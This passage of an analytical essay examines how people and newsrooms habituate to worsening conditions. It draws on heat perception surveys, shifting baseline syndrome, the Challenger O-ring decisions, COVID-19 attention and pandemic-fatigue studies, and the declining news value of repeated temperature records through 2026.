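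Survey answers suggest that many Americans notice worsening heat. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* (Hyde and Albarracín, 2023) analysed the answers of 1,605 US adults about the weather in 2022. 56% said excessive daytime heat across the country was worse than in previous years, and 7% said it was better. We would expect a more even split if people quickly came to see recent heat as normal. However, the contiguous United States had just had its third-hottest summer on record, which may stand out even against recent years.

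Of the respondents, 66% also said weather-related disasters had become more severe around the country, but only 40% said so of their own community. One explanation is that people learn about the country from the news but judge their own area from experience, which would make their local judgements more likely to be affected by a shifting sense of what is normal. But many communities may also not have had a disaster.

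Record temperatures, which also make news, had a small effect on respondents' answers about excessive heat. Each day that broke a local heat record moved a respondent's answer by about 0.008 points on a five-point scale, and the average respondent had experienced 7.2 such days that year. Record days did not significantly change belief in climate change. Hyde and Albarracín also describe a meta-analysis of 73 papers on whether experiencing weather affects climate beliefs. Some found a connection, but many did not, especially those with the best methods for identifying a cause.

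Asking people directly about long-term change also gives mixed results. *On people's perceptions of climate change and its impacts in a hotspot* compared residents' impressions of winter cold with temperature records at three altitudes. Most people in the midlands correctly said that winters had become less cold. Many highlanders thought the cold had increased, contrary to the 37-year trend, although some highland data were missing and very cold days and nights were becoming more frequent. The lowlands had no clear trend, and people there split almost evenly between more cold, less cold and no change. People seem able to recognise a gradual change when it is strong and consistent, even if they don't mention it unprompted.

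Moore and colleagues suggested that sudden disasters such as storms, floods and wildfires might be harder to normalise than a slow rise in temperature, because they are more noticeable and do more damage. *Hurricanes Increase Climate Change Conversations on Twitter* (Torricelli, Falkenberg and colleagues, 2023) examined 65 million posts about 18 major hurricanes between 2010 and 2022. After a hurricane hit, references to climate change in the affected regions rose by an average of 80%, and by up to 200% for the largest hurricanes. But an average across 18 hurricanes doesn't show whether people who have been through several respond less to each new one.

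### Baselines that shift between generations

A reference level can also move because people with longer memories retire or die. The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly named this "shifting baseline syndrome" in a 1995 essay. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures later losses from there. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and treats those as normal. If stocks halve during each of three successive careers, each generation records a loss of 50%, but the total loss is 87.5%.

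*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies of how people of different ages perceive environmental change. The studies contained 77 measures, of which 64 had a clear direction. In 55 of these, older people had a higher standard for the environment or perceived more change. The pattern was most consistent for the depletion of natural resources such as fish, where it appeared in 22 of 23 measures. For climate change, it appeared in 24 of 31.

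Soga and Gaston counted the direction of each result, ignoring its size and statistical significance, because the studies were too different for a standard meta-analysis. They also warn that fisheries researchers who found no difference between age groups may not have published their results. About 80% of the measures came from people such as fishers and farmers, who have unusually close contact with nature. A difference between age groups does not prove that younger people are mistaken, since older people may remember the past as better than it was.

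Written records don't necessarily stop people from treating recent conditions as normal. In *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia*, Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared Chinese accounts of droughts and floods from 1470 to 1900 with evidence from tree rings. The accounts came mainly from official histories and local gazetteers. They matched the tree rings more closely when the researchers compared each year with a window of roughly 20 to 40 years than when they compared it with the whole period, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the writers had judged severity by a constant standard.

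The improvement was modest, raising a correlation of only 0.19 between the two records by at most about 5% over the full period. Within separate 200-year periods, the best window averaged 33 years and improved the correlation by up to about 20%. Song and colleagues also simulated a society of record-keepers, and the simulation reproduced the pattern when they compared each year with what they had lived through, but not when they relied on a shared archive.

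A window of 20 to 40 years is much longer than Moore's two to eight years. The difference makes sense because a person may forget an ordinary cool week within a few years but remember a severe flood for life. So the shorter window probably doesn't apply to every kind of risk indicator.

Scientists today choose their reference period openly, but the choice still affects how serious a number looks. *Decoding climate anomalies* uses the heatwave of August 2003 as an example. Most decision-makers would probably not consider it extreme compared with the average for 2018–2022, a hot and dry period, but they would compared with a 30-year average. An agency that keeps moving its reference period forward can therefore make a worsening danger look stable, even if all its figures are correct.

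### Accepted damage before the Challenger accident

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar process within NASA, which kept flying the space shuttle despite signs of trouble in its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of each booster, and the designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings. Engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They investigated and concluded that the joint still had a sufficient safety margin, and the flights continued.

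When more damage appeared on later flights, engineers and managers compared it with damage they had already accepted. When it was worse, they analysed it further and widened their definition of acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. On 28 January 1986, a joint failed after a very cold night, and the seven people aboard Challenger died.

Twenty-four earlier shuttle missions had returned safely, which gave the engineers some reason for confidence, but less than it might seem. If each flight had a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be more than one in three. A safe return showed that the damage had not been fatal that time, but not how close the joint had come to failing.

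In Vaughan's account, the people involved mostly followed NASA's procedures, and each decision looked reasonable in light of the one before. This differs from the common story, in which managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to a schedule. The evening before the launch, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, still argued against flying in such cold weather. But NASA had accepted O-ring damage for years, so the engineers had to show why this flight was different, and they didn't have enough data on cold launches to persuade their managers.

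## Whether people grew numb to COVID-19 death counts

During COVID-19, researchers could look for numbing outside the laboratory, because people in many countries could check a death toll every day for two years or more. Commentators often said that the public had stopped feeling anything about the toll. Attention and fear did fade during 2020, but very unevenly, and people had several reasons besides numbing to pay less attention.

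### Who stopped following the news

The usual evidence of numbness is Pew's finding that the share of Americans following COVID-19 news very closely fell from 57% in late March 2020 to 37% in October. In *Americans Plan To Follow Election Returns Closely* (Mitchell, Jurkowitz and colleagues, 2020), the share following it at least "fairly" closely fell less over the same period, from 92% to 79%, so most people who became less attentive had not stopped following the news altogether.

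Whether surveys show a decline also depends on when they start. Those that start in March 2020 show one because that was near the peak of public alarm. But YouGov found that 77% of Americans were following the pandemic very or somewhat closely about a year into it, up from 68% in February 2020.

Pew Research Center's *Republicans’ views on COVID-19 shifted over course of 2020; Democrats’ hardly budged* shows how many people in each party paid very close attention, counting independents with the party they lean towards. The table adds rounded national death counts.

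| Survey in 2020 | Republicans | Democrats | US deaths so far | Deaths per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-March | 48% | 53% | About 100 | Under 50 |
| Late April | 43% | 49% | About 50,000 | About 2,000 |
| Early June | 35% | 44% | About 110,000 | Under 1,000 |
| Early September | 26% | 44% | About 185,000 | Under 1,000 |
| Early October | 27% | 47% | About 210,000 | About 700 |
| Late November | 28% | 47% | About 260,000 | About 1,500 |

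In both parties, attention fell between March and April, when daily deaths were soaring, and hardly changed between October and November, when they roughly doubled. Habituation could produce this pattern. But over the whole period, attention fell by 20 points among Republicans and only 6 among Democrats, although both saw the same national toll. They also knew the toll about equally well, with 63% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats picking the right figure in October, according to Mitchell and colleagues. If people simply respond weakly to large numbers, the two parties should have lost interest at a similar rate.

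Republicans also became more likely to think people were exaggerating the seriousness of the outbreak, with the share rising from 47% in late April to 66% in September. Between March and late April, the share who thought the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had exaggerated the risks rose from 26% to 38% among Republicans and fell from 16% to 11% among Democrats. The surveys can't show which change came first. Some people may have stopped following the news because they thought the outbreak was overblown, while others may have decided it was overblown because they were tired of the news.

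### Marking 100,000 and one million deaths

As the US toll approached 100,000 in May 2020, the New York Times filled its front page with the names of 1,000 people who had died, and President Trump ordered flags to half-staff. President Biden gave the same order two years later, when the toll reached one million.

The first of these milestones, 100,000 deaths, fell between two of Pew's surveys. A smaller share of respondents reported paying very close attention in the second, so coverage of the milestone did not reverse the decline, though it may have revived interest for a few days. The milestone also came two days after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis, and the protests that followed soon dominated the news.

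When the US death toll reached one million, about 300 Americans were dying of COVID-19 each day, roughly a third of the rate when it reached 100,000 in late May 2020. Someone who reacted more calmly to the second milestone faced a total ten times as large but many fewer deaths each day.

### Death and emotion in tweets from 12 countries

In *Public risk perception and emotion on Twitter during the Covid-19 pandemic*, Dyer and Kolic (2020) looked for evidence of feeling, which surveys about following the news don't measure. They analyzed about 20 million English and Spanish tweets about COVID-19, posted by people in 12 countries between March and June 2020. A program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count calculated the percentage of words in each tweet that belonged to categories such as death, anger and anxiety. They averaged the results for each country and day, then compared the averages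 with the number of deaths.

Emotional words in tweets were most common in mid-to-late March and then declined, while words about death became more common. Anger, anxiety and swearing tended to be lower when daily deaths were higher, and English-language tweets became more analytical. But sadness rose with deaths in Argentina, Chile and Colombia. Dyer and Kolic interpret the overall pattern as psychophysical numbing.

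But emotional language declined in every country, including Britain and Spain, where daily deaths were falling by May. If large death counts dulled people's feelings through their size alone, emotion should have recovered there as the counts fell. Dyer and Kolic note in a footnote that running totals matched most word categories better than daily deaths did, but they used daily deaths because people's memories are finite. A running total only rises with time, so its better fit suggests that the decline depended on how long the pandemic had lasted. That would be consistent with habituation, but also with people calming down as they learned more.

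Dyer and Kolic then tested whether people were talking about death itself less emotionally. They built networks that link words that appear in the same tweet. If people were growing numb, words about death and words about emotion should be further apart in these networks on days with more deaths. On average across the countries, the correlation between this distance and daily deaths was almost three times as high as in randomly rewired networks. But the correlation was low in Argentina, India and Spain, and in Chile and Mexico it was about as high in the random networks as in the real ones.

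The analysis of words also had problems. The program treats "positive" as emotional, although in these tweets it usually referred to a test result. Usually, only 10–20% of the tweets contained enough of the relevant words to contribute to the networks. Dyer and Kolic conclude that this evidence favours numbing but is "not definitive".

They also used the logarithmic and power laws to examine how quickly talk of death grew as daily deaths rose. The table gives their estimates of the constant k in the logarithmic law and the exponent b in the power law. The last column shows how much more common the power law predicts words about death would become if daily deaths doubled.

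| Country | k | b | Effect of doubling daily deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1.04 | 0.36 | +29% |
| United Kingdom | 0.75 | 0.36 | +28% |
| United States | 0.79 | 0.31 | +24% |
| Canada | 0.60 | 0.29 | +22% |
| Argentina | 1.04 | 0.16 | +12% |
| Mexico | 0.85 | 0.14 | +10% |
| India | 0.33 | 0.13 | +9% |
| Colombia | 0.60 | 0.11 | +8% |
| Nigeria | 0.46 | 0.10 | +7% |
| South Africa | 0.28 | 0.09 | +6% |
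| Chile | 0.58 | 0.09 | +6% |
| Spain | −0.02 | 0.01 | No clear relationship |

The American exponent is close to the 0.32 from the laboratory experiment on war deaths, but most of the others are far lower. The logarithmic and power laws both fitted the data slightly better than a straight line, with typical errors of 14.9% and 15.1% of the range of scores, compared with 16.0% for the straight line. The logarithmic law fitted best in seven countries, but the straight line did in India, Nigeria and Spain.

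A flattening curve may be weak evidence of numbness here, because the score is a percentage of words. If 2% of the words concern death on a day when ten people die, that share cannot rise a hundredfold when a thousand people die. The data also include only tweets about COVID-19, so people who lost interest and stopped posting about it disappear from the sample. The data therefore cannot show how many people were still paying attention.

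### Anxiety about shared articles

In *Desensitization to Fear-Inducing COVID-19 Health News on Twitter*, Stevens, Oh and Taylor (2021) examined whether alarming news lost its effect on the people who shared it. They collected 1,465 tweets from January to early December 2020 that linked to news articles about COVID-19 in the United States. They used a word-counting program to measure the percentage of anxiety words, such as "risk" and "worried", in each article and tweet. They then looked up the national death toll on the day of each tweet and sorted the tolls into four ranges, the lowest ending at 22,252 deaths and the highest beginning at 193,322.

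Tweets were less likely to contain anxiety words when the death toll was higher. In the third and fourth ranges of the toll, the odds were 0.41 and 0.42 times those in the first. On the most natural reading of the model, the share of tweets with anxiety words fell from about 10% at first to about 4% later, among those linking to an article without such words. The articles people shared also contained less anxious language as the toll rose.

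Stevens and colleagues go further and conclude that articles seemed to lose their ability to make readers anxious. Their results don't support this well. In the first range, each extra percentage point of anxiety words in an article multiplied the odds of anxiety in the tweet by 2.65. If articles were losing their effect, that multiplier should have shrunk as the toll rose, so the model's interaction terms for the three higher ranges should have been below 1. They were 0.71, 1.32 and 1.90, and none was statistically significant. Taken at face value, the last one means the multiplier had grown to about 5.

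The researchers also counted the anxiety words in tweets that contained any. The interaction terms were 0.78, 0.61 and 0.78, which points towards a weaker effect of alarming articles, but again none was statistically significant at the usual level.

It is safer to conclude only that tweets became calmer, because the death toll may not have been the reason. The toll is cumulative, so its four ranges correspond to four consecutive parts of 2020. Anything else that changed that year, such as people's knowledge of the virus or what journalists covered, would look like an effect of the toll. Comparing states where deaths rose at different times would be a better test.

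### The dispute over "pandemic fatigue"

In 2020 the European office of the World Health Organization (WHO) warned that people were becoming tired of taking precautions, and called this pandemic fatigue. *COVID-19 pandemic fatigue and its sociodemographic and psycho-behavioral correlates*, a study from Hong Kong, quotes the WHO's definition of it as a gradual loss of motivation to follow recommended precautions, influenced by people's emotions, experiences and perceptions.

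*Pandemic fatigue?*, a January 2021 opinion article by the psychologists Reicher and Drury, lists three occasions in 2020 when the idea was used in Britain to argue for delaying or loosening restrictions, starting before the first lockdown. Reicher and Drury, who were advising the government at the time, argue that the public had mostly kept to the rules.

In *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours*, Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues (2021) analysed 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries and mobile-phone location data from 124, accounting for how strict each government's rules were. Five to six months after a country's first required measure, people scored 0.68 points lower on a five-point scale for avoiding gatherings and 0.54 points lower for avoiding going out. Two months later, both scores had risen slightly. Mask-wearing rose throughout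 and ended almost one point higher.

People who no longer felt any danger would presumably have become careless about masks too. Petherick and colleagues suggest that wearing a mask takes little effort and becomes a habit, whereas not seeing friends gets harder over time. They doubt that money was the main reason distancing declined, because it declined at least as much in rich countries as in poor ones. When they accounted for trends in deaths and for online searches, the decline in distancing remained but most of the later recovery disappeared, so the recovery may largely have been a response to rising danger. They did not measure fatigue directly, and they treat it as one of several possible causes.

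Reicher and Drury report that over 90% of people in Britain were following most of the rules most of the time. They think the public got the opposite impression because the news covers house parties rather than evenings at home. But they put adherence to self-isolation among infected people and their contacts at only about 18%, which they attribute to a lack of means. During the first lockdown, the poorest people were three times less likely to self-isolate than the richest but equally motivated to do so. In New York, which offered money, food and hotel rooms, adherence was as high as 95%, though that figure rests partly on a personal communication from an adviser to the mayor.

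The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Average distancing in the 14 countries started at 4.24 out of 5 and fell by about 15%, so people were still keeping their distance fairly often. A survey of whether people follow the rules most of the time could miss that decline. Some of Reicher and Drury's figures also come from Britain's second lockdown, when distancing had already begun to recover elsewhere. Their point about people's means convincingly explains who could self-isolate, but it explains a decline over time less well, because people in crowded homes had just as little space in March as in September.

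*Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence*, a Dutch study of 20,475 people between December 2020 and March 2022, also counts against the idea that people grew steadily more fatigued. Their support for most measures rose and fell with the severity of the pandemic and the strictness of the rules, but their behaviour was mostly stable. The study started too late to capture the decline that Petherick and colleagues found in 2020.

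People disagree partly about what counts as fatigue. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* lists keeping informed as one of the recommended behaviours that people can tire of. Under this definition, someone who avoids the news but wears a mask every day is already somewhat fatigued. The researchers also ran an experiment with 1,584 people, in which lowering participants' motivation reduced their intention to take precautions. This is good evidence that fatigue can affect what people plan to do, but it doesn't show how much of the actual decline in precautions fatigue caused.

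When researchers used this scale in South Korea and China, people complained most about hearing and talking about the virus. *Korean and Chinese citizens’ pandemic fatigue and related factors* reports an average score of 3.67 for overall fatigue in South Korea, but 4.28 for being tired of media discussion of COVID-19.

Being weary of a subject is almost the opposite of being numb to it. A numb person can watch another report on the death toll without minding, while a weary person changes the channel because the report is unpleasant. Many weary people also keep watching. Next TV's *Pew Study Shows Some COVID-19 News Fatigue* describes the survey, in which 71% of Americans said they needed breaks from the news and 87% were following it at least fairly closely.

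### Which explanations fit the timing

Vaccination cannot explain the decline in attention during 2020, because the American and British programmes began only that December. It is a better explanation for calm in 2021 and 2022, when vaccinated people could reasonably feel safer even though many people were still dying. More than 30,000 people died with COVID-19 in the UK between November 2021 and June 2022, or about 4,000 a month, according to East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). The omicron variant was milder, but it spread so easily that an estimated 5 million people were infected at its peak.

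Regular reporting ended later still. Florida switched from daily to weekly reports in June 2021, and the CDC did the same nationally in October 2022. Johns Hopkins University stopped updating its widely used tracker in March 2023. Low attention after these dates is weak evidence of numbing, since people had fewer new figures to react to. Falling interest may also have made it easier to stop publishing them.

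Learning fits the spring of 2020 much better. In March people urgently needed to know how the virus spread and whether schools would close, and by May they had answers to many such questions. This could explain why attention fell and mask-wearing increased while deaths were rising. Learning doesn't explain why Republicans kept losing interest over the summer while Democrats did not. Political identity accounts for that gap, but not for the earlier decline in both parties.

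Numbing is most plausible as an explanation for the change in emotional language, which occurred in 12 countries with very different politics. But even that change may have depended less on the size of the death toll than on its predictability. Dyer and Kolic cite Bhatia's finding that unexpected events provoke stronger feelings on Twitter than expected ones. Another few hundred deaths would have been shocking in early March but would have surprised nobody by May.

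The American surveys of late 2020 are the hardest to explain without some kind of habituation. Daily deaths roughly doubled between early October and late November, before vaccines were available to the public, and the danger to most people was increasing. Yet the share of people paying very close attention rose by one point among Republicans and did not change among Democrats. The presidential election drew some of the public's attention that autumn, but it was over by the November survey.

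## Why record announcements lose news value

By May 2020, another few hundred COVID-19 deaths surprised few people. Temperature records lose their surprise in a similar way, and this matters even before the public hears about them, because most people learn of a record only if an editor decides to report it. News value means the qualities, such as novelty, that lead editors to select a story. Every record is a new extreme, but records come often in a warming climate, so each one is less surprising than the rare records of a stable climate, even though the temperature is higher.

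### How editors choose stories

The classic account of news values is *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965) by Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge. They studied how four Norwegian newspapers reported crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus, and proposed twelve factors that help an event become news. It helps if the event is large, unexpected, negative and easy to interpret, and if it involves powerful countries or famous people. A daily paper can also report an event more easily if it happens within a day, while a process that takes years goes unnoticed until it reaches a climax. Their example is a dam, which makes the news when it opens rather than while workers are building it.

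Global warming is gradual, like the building of a dam, and a record gives editors an event to report, like the dam's opening. A record has a date, a number and a simple meaning, but it has no central character, and after several records a new one is no longer unexpected. Galtung and Ruge thought that a subject already in the news tends to stay there for a while, so repetition doesn't always make a story less newsworthy.

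Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill tested the list in 2001 on more than a thousand stories in three British newspapers. Many of the stories were about celebrities or were simply entertaining, and the original factors didn't cover these well. Their revised list had ten values, including surprise, magnitude, bad news, good news, celebrity, entertainment and follow-ups to earlier stories. In 2017 they added others, such as conflict, drama, strong pictures and how likely people are to share a story online.

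Editors can present a temperature record as good news. In *The impact of the climate crisis is now obvious, and terrifying*, former Guardian editor Rusbridger (2026) complains about front pages that celebrated Britain's warmest May on record with pictures of children leaping into outdoor pools. He thinks editors should reconsider their news values for climate stories.

These lists of news values come mostly from stories that newspapers published, so they tell us less about why editors rejected others. They are also long enough to explain almost any choice after the fact. I think they are most useful for showing that records mainly lose surprise with repetition but keep other qualities, such as magnitude.

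### The issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs described how whole subjects gain and lose attention in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). His issue-attention cycle has five stages:

1. Before the public notices the problem, it may already be serious, and some experts are alarmed.
2. A dramatic event makes the public suddenly aware of it. People are alarmed, but also confident that society can solve it quickly.
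3. People realise that a solution would cost a lot of money and require sacrifices, partly because many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
4. Interest declines. Some people become discouraged, others find the subject threatening and stop thinking about it, and others get bored. By then another issue is usually entering the second stage.
5. The problem receives little attention, with occasional revivals. Laws and agencies created earlier may continue to work on it, and it gets more attention on average than it did before anyone discovered it.

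Downs argued that interest in a problem can fall even when the problem hasn't improved. He thought this was most likely when a problem harms only a minority at any one time, its causes benefit many people, and it isn't exciting in itself. Slow warming fits all three conditions fairly well, though a heatwave or wildfire does not.

The cycle is hard to test. Coverage of climate change has peaked several times, and the six years with the most coverage since 2004 are 2021, 2022, 2023, 2019, 2007 and 2009, according to *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* from the Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO) at the University of Colorado Boulder. Each new peak could be called a revival in the fifth stage, but then hardly any pattern would count against the theory.

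### How much surprise a record holds

Suppose the climate has no trend and each year's temperature varies independently around the same average. After n years, each year is equally likely to have been the hottest, so the latest has a 1/n chance of setting a record. In a series that starts in 1850, 2026 is the 177th year, so its chance is 1 in 177, or about 0.6%.

Information theory measures surprise in bits:

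surprise = log₂(1/p)

The surprise of an event, in bits, is −log₂ p, where p is the event's probability. A fair coin landing heads gives one bit, and two heads in a row give two. A record in the 177th year of a stable climate gives about 7.5 bits, as much as seven or eight heads in a row. If warming produces a record every third year, each record gives about 1.6 bits, less than two heads in a row.

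The second case is close to what has happened. In NASA's series, which starts in 1880, nine of the 27 years from 1998 to 2024 set or tied the record: 1998, 2005, 2010, 2014, 2015, 2016, 2020, 2023 and 2024. A stable climate would produce about 0.2 records on average in the same period.

Someone who already accepts that the climate is warming learns little from another record, and most editors who handle climate stories probably accept it by now. A record is still useful evidence for someone who doubts the warming, because it is 59 times as likely in a climate that breaks the record every third year as in the 177th year of a stable one.

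Forecasts reduce the surprise further. In early November 2026, *State of the climate* (Hausfather, 2026) estimated the chance that 2026 would beat 2024 as the hottest year, and made a similar estimate for 2027. The table converts some of these chances into bits.

| Possible record | Chance | Surprise if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 177th year of a stable climate | 0.6% | 7.5 bits |
| Any year, if records come every third year | 33% | 1.6 bits |
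| 2026, average of six datasets | 67% | 0.6 bits |
| 2027 | 96% | 0.06 bits |

The forecast for 2027 is about 1.7 °C above pre-industrial levels, which would be far hotter than any year so far. Readers who know the forecast would therefore be much less surprised by a record than by a year without one, which would carry 4.6 bits of information. An editor who chose stories only by how surprising they are would cover the 2027 temperature only if it did not set a record.

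Bits measure how unexpected an event is, not how much it matters. The calculation also treats a record broken by 0.01 °C the same as one broken by 0.3 °C, so it doesn't capture how surprising a large jump can be when some kind of record was almost certain.

Monthly records add to the repetition because each calendar month has its own. In a temperature series that starts in 1940, a stable climate would now produce a record-warm calendar month, such as a "warmest October," about once every seven years. If each calendar month broke its record every third year, there would be about four such announcements a year.

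### Three kinds of heat news in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, journalists covered a probable second place, an ordinary monthly record and the crossing of a round number, so their treatment of the three can be compared. A very strong El Niño, the phase of a Pacific climate pattern that temporarily warms the globe, was then adding to human-caused warming.

On 6 November the EU's Copernicus Climate Change Service announced that October had been the warmest October on record, at 1.75 °C above the average for 1850–1900. It added that 2026 would most likely be the second-warmest year, with about a 20% chance of matching or passing 2024. Hürriyet Daily News' *2026 'most likely' to be second-hottest year on record* (2026) led with the probable second place and left the October record until the fifth paragraph. Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026)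 led with the 1.5 °C threshold and mentioned the October record in the fourth paragraph.

The year's second place may have been put above the monthly record because a whole year matters more than a month. Copernicus may also have stressed the year in its own announcement. August had already been the warmest August on record, so another monthly record was no longer much of a novelty.

The year's ranking was also unclear. The chance of a record in 2026 ranged from under 20% in Copernicus's dataset to 97% in the one from Berkeley Earth, an American research group. Hausfather expected the agencies to disagree in January about which year was hottest. Galtung and Ruge would predict less coverage for an ambiguous result like this, even though the difference between the two years is tiny.

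*The first month above 2C* (Hausfather, 2026) reports that November was 2.05 °C above pre-industrial levels in the preliminary Copernicus data, the first of 1,043 months to reach 2 °C. It beat the previous record, from December 2023, by 0.27 °C. No earlier month had broken the record by more than 0.19 °C.

Journalists found several ways to present November's record heat as news. The Korea Herald's *World crosses 2C warming threshold in November* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, led with the round number of 2 °C. Scripps News' *'Crazy' November record heat was so far above normal* (2026), from the Associated Press, stressed that such warmth had come seven or eight years earlier than many climate models projected. Baddour (2026), in *Global Temperatures Surpass 2 Degrees Above Pre-Industrial Levels for First Consecutive Week*, had reported the first full week above 2 °C two days before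 the month's figure came out.

A few articles can't show how much coverage each announcement received, but they suggest that a large jump past a round number gives journalists more to write about than another record for the warmest October. November had both the jump and the round number, so we can't tell which mattered more. Experiments on thresholds are a better way to separate the two effects.

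### Why one month above 2 °C does not breach the Paris Agreement

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2 °C and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. The Korea Herald explains that these goals refer to warming over decades, so a single month or year above those levels does not breach them. Scientists often use averages of about 20 years, which smooth out El Niño and other natural swings.

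One month makes almost no difference to a 20-year average. If November 2026 had been 1.45 °C above pre-industrial levels instead of 2.05 °C, the average for a 20-year period that included it would be lower by 0.6/240, or 0.0025 °C. The month is still a bad sign, because an El Niño of the same strength would not have pushed a cooler climate past 2 °C.

The distinction between temporary and lasting warming also applied when 2024 became the first calendar year above 1.5 °C. *Planet recorded hottest year in 2024, broke key 1.5 degree Celsius threshold* (Borenstein, 2025) described the planet as having passed the threshold temporarily. In November 2026, Copernicus was virtually certain that 2026 would become the second such year and expected the four-year average for 2023–2026 to exceed 1.5 °C. The four-year average is stronger evidence of lasting warming, but the reports gave more prominence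 to the single-year result.

A single threshold can produce a long series of "firsts". Five days exceeded 2 °C in the winter of 2023–24. The first full week and the first month above 2 °C came in November 2026, and a first year may follow. By the time the long-term average passes 2 °C, the public may have read several times that the world has already passed it. Hausfather expects another month or two above 2 °C during this El Niño, but they would not be the first.

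When a threshold is crossed also depends on the reference period. On 28 November the global temperature was 2.3 °C above pre-industrial levels, the largest daily difference on record, but only 1.4 °C above the 1991–2020 average for that date.

### Whether coverage per record has fallen

The most widely used counts of climate coverage come from MeCCO, which monitors 131 newspapers, radio stations and television channels in 59 countries for items that contain "climate change" or "global warming", or the equivalent in 13 other languages. Coverage in 2023 was 4% lower than in 2022 and 14% lower than in 2021 (Malay Mail, 2024). Coverage in 2025 was 14% lower than in 2024 and 38% below the 2021 peak. The table shows these percentages as an approximate index.

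| Year | Global temperature | Climate coverage (2021 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | No record | 100 |
| 2022 | No record | 90 |
| 2023 | Hottest year so far | 86 |
| 2024 | Hottest year so far, first above 1.5 °C | 72 |
| 2025 | Third-hottest | 62 |

Coverage fell in both record years, so the records did not stop the decline. It fell by a similar percentage in 2024, which set a record, and 2025, which did not. These totals include all climate stories, from political speeches to floods, so dividing them by the number of records would not show how much coverage a record gets.

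The fall continued in 2026 and then slowed. MeCCO's *We live in troubled times* (2026) reports that coverage from January to May was 35% lower than in the same months of 2025. For January to August, MeCCO reports a 25% drop. If coverage was spread fairly evenly over 2025, these figures imply a drop of only about 8% for June to August, when Europe had severe heatwaves.

The decline varied by region. Newspapers in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East published more about climate in many months of 2023 than in the same month of any earlier year, according to MeCCO's review of the year. If editors everywhere were tired of records, we would expect coverage in those regions to have fallen too.

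A direct test would be to count the stories about each "hottest year" announcement. The only such count seems to be in Media Matters' *National TV news nearly ignore announcement confirming 2023 as the hottest year* (2024). Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors the American media, searched the main national networks on 9 and 10 January 2024, after Copernicus announced the record. It found 11 minutes of coverage in five segments. CNN broadcast seven of those minutes and ABC about 30 seconds, while CBS, NBC and Fox News did not cover the announcement.

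Eleven minutes is very little, but there is no comparable count for the record years 2015, 2016 or 2024. The search also left out passing mentions and ended before 12 January, when NASA and the US weather agency NOAA announced their own figures, which some American producers may have been waiting for. Major newspapers did cover the Copernicus announcement.

Older television figures suggest that records may never have had much news value. Mother Jones (2017) reports that the evening and Sunday news programmes on four American networks gave climate change 146 minutes in 2015 and 50 in 2016, although both years set records. Media Matters later counted a different set of programmes, so its totals aren't comparable with these. It found more than 1,300 minutes of coverage in both 2021 and 2022, which set no records. *How broadcast TV networks covered climate change in 2024* reports that coverage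 then fell to 771 minutes in 2024, and Media Matters found 505 minutes in 2025.

The effect of a record on news coverage is hard to isolate. In January 2025, agencies confirmed that 2024 was the hottest year on record and the first above 1.5 °C of warming. MeCCO found that global newspaper coverage of climate change was 27% higher that month than in December, while American television coverage rose by 168%. But wildfires were also destroying neighbourhoods in Los Angeles, and Donald Trump was returning to office and withdrawing the United States from the Paris Agreement. MeCCO attributes the rise mainly to the fires and the new administration's policies.

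The data are too limited to determine whether coverage per record has fallen. The evidence for a decline in climate coverage as a whole is much stronger, but boredom with records is only one possible cause.

### Competing news and hot weather

In SPIKE Center for Sustainability Education's *Climate change media coverage fell 14% in 2025* (2026), MeCCO's director Max Boykoff blames the fall on newsroom job cuts, competition from other stories and the politicisation of climate science, and says editors may sense that readers are tired of the subject. In *The worrying question about climate journalism right now*, the climate journalist Chris Mooney lists the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and the 2024 American election among the competing stories.

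Climate has also become a smaller share of the news that remains, so job cuts can't explain the whole decline. Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever* (2026) reports that, in a database of 248 American online outlets, the phrase "climate change" appeared in 2.4% of articles in 2021, 1.3% in 2025 and 1.1% in the first three months of 2026.

Mooney suspects fatigue, partly because governments have made so little progress. This fatigue resembles the discouragement in Downs's fourth stage. As evidence, he points to the 362 articles on climate change that five leading American newspapers published in November 2025, the month of the UN climate conference in Brazil. Coverage usually peaks during these conferences, but that total was lower than in any other month of the year except May. However, the American government had not sent a delegation, which gave reporters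 less to write about, and worldwide coverage rose slightly.

Editors still cover heat that people can feel. In France, the environment's share of news airtime was 2.8% in March 2026, the lowest since measurements began in 2023, and then reached 19%, the highest, during a heatwave in the week of 22 June. Observatoire des Médias sur l'Écologie's *Bilan du premier semestre 2026* (2026), which gives these figures, concludes that the environment gets coverage only when an event forces it onto the news. Boredom with the subject alone doesn't seem to explain such a quick rise.

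Coverage of that June heatwave also shows a weakness in counts based on search terms. According to Morning Star's *Nearly three in four heatwave newspaper stories failed to mention climate crisis* (2026), nine British newspapers and news sites published nearly 2,500 articles about the heatwave in a week, but 72% did not mention climate. A search for "climate change" would miss most of them. Falling counts may therefore partly reflect journalists dropping the phrase while still reporting the heat.

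### What readers have room for

People may have a limited capacity for worry, much as newspapers have limited space. According to this "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which Elke Weber applied to climate change, more worry about one danger leaves less for others. COVID-19 was an unusually good test because a frightening new danger arrived while the climate kept warming.

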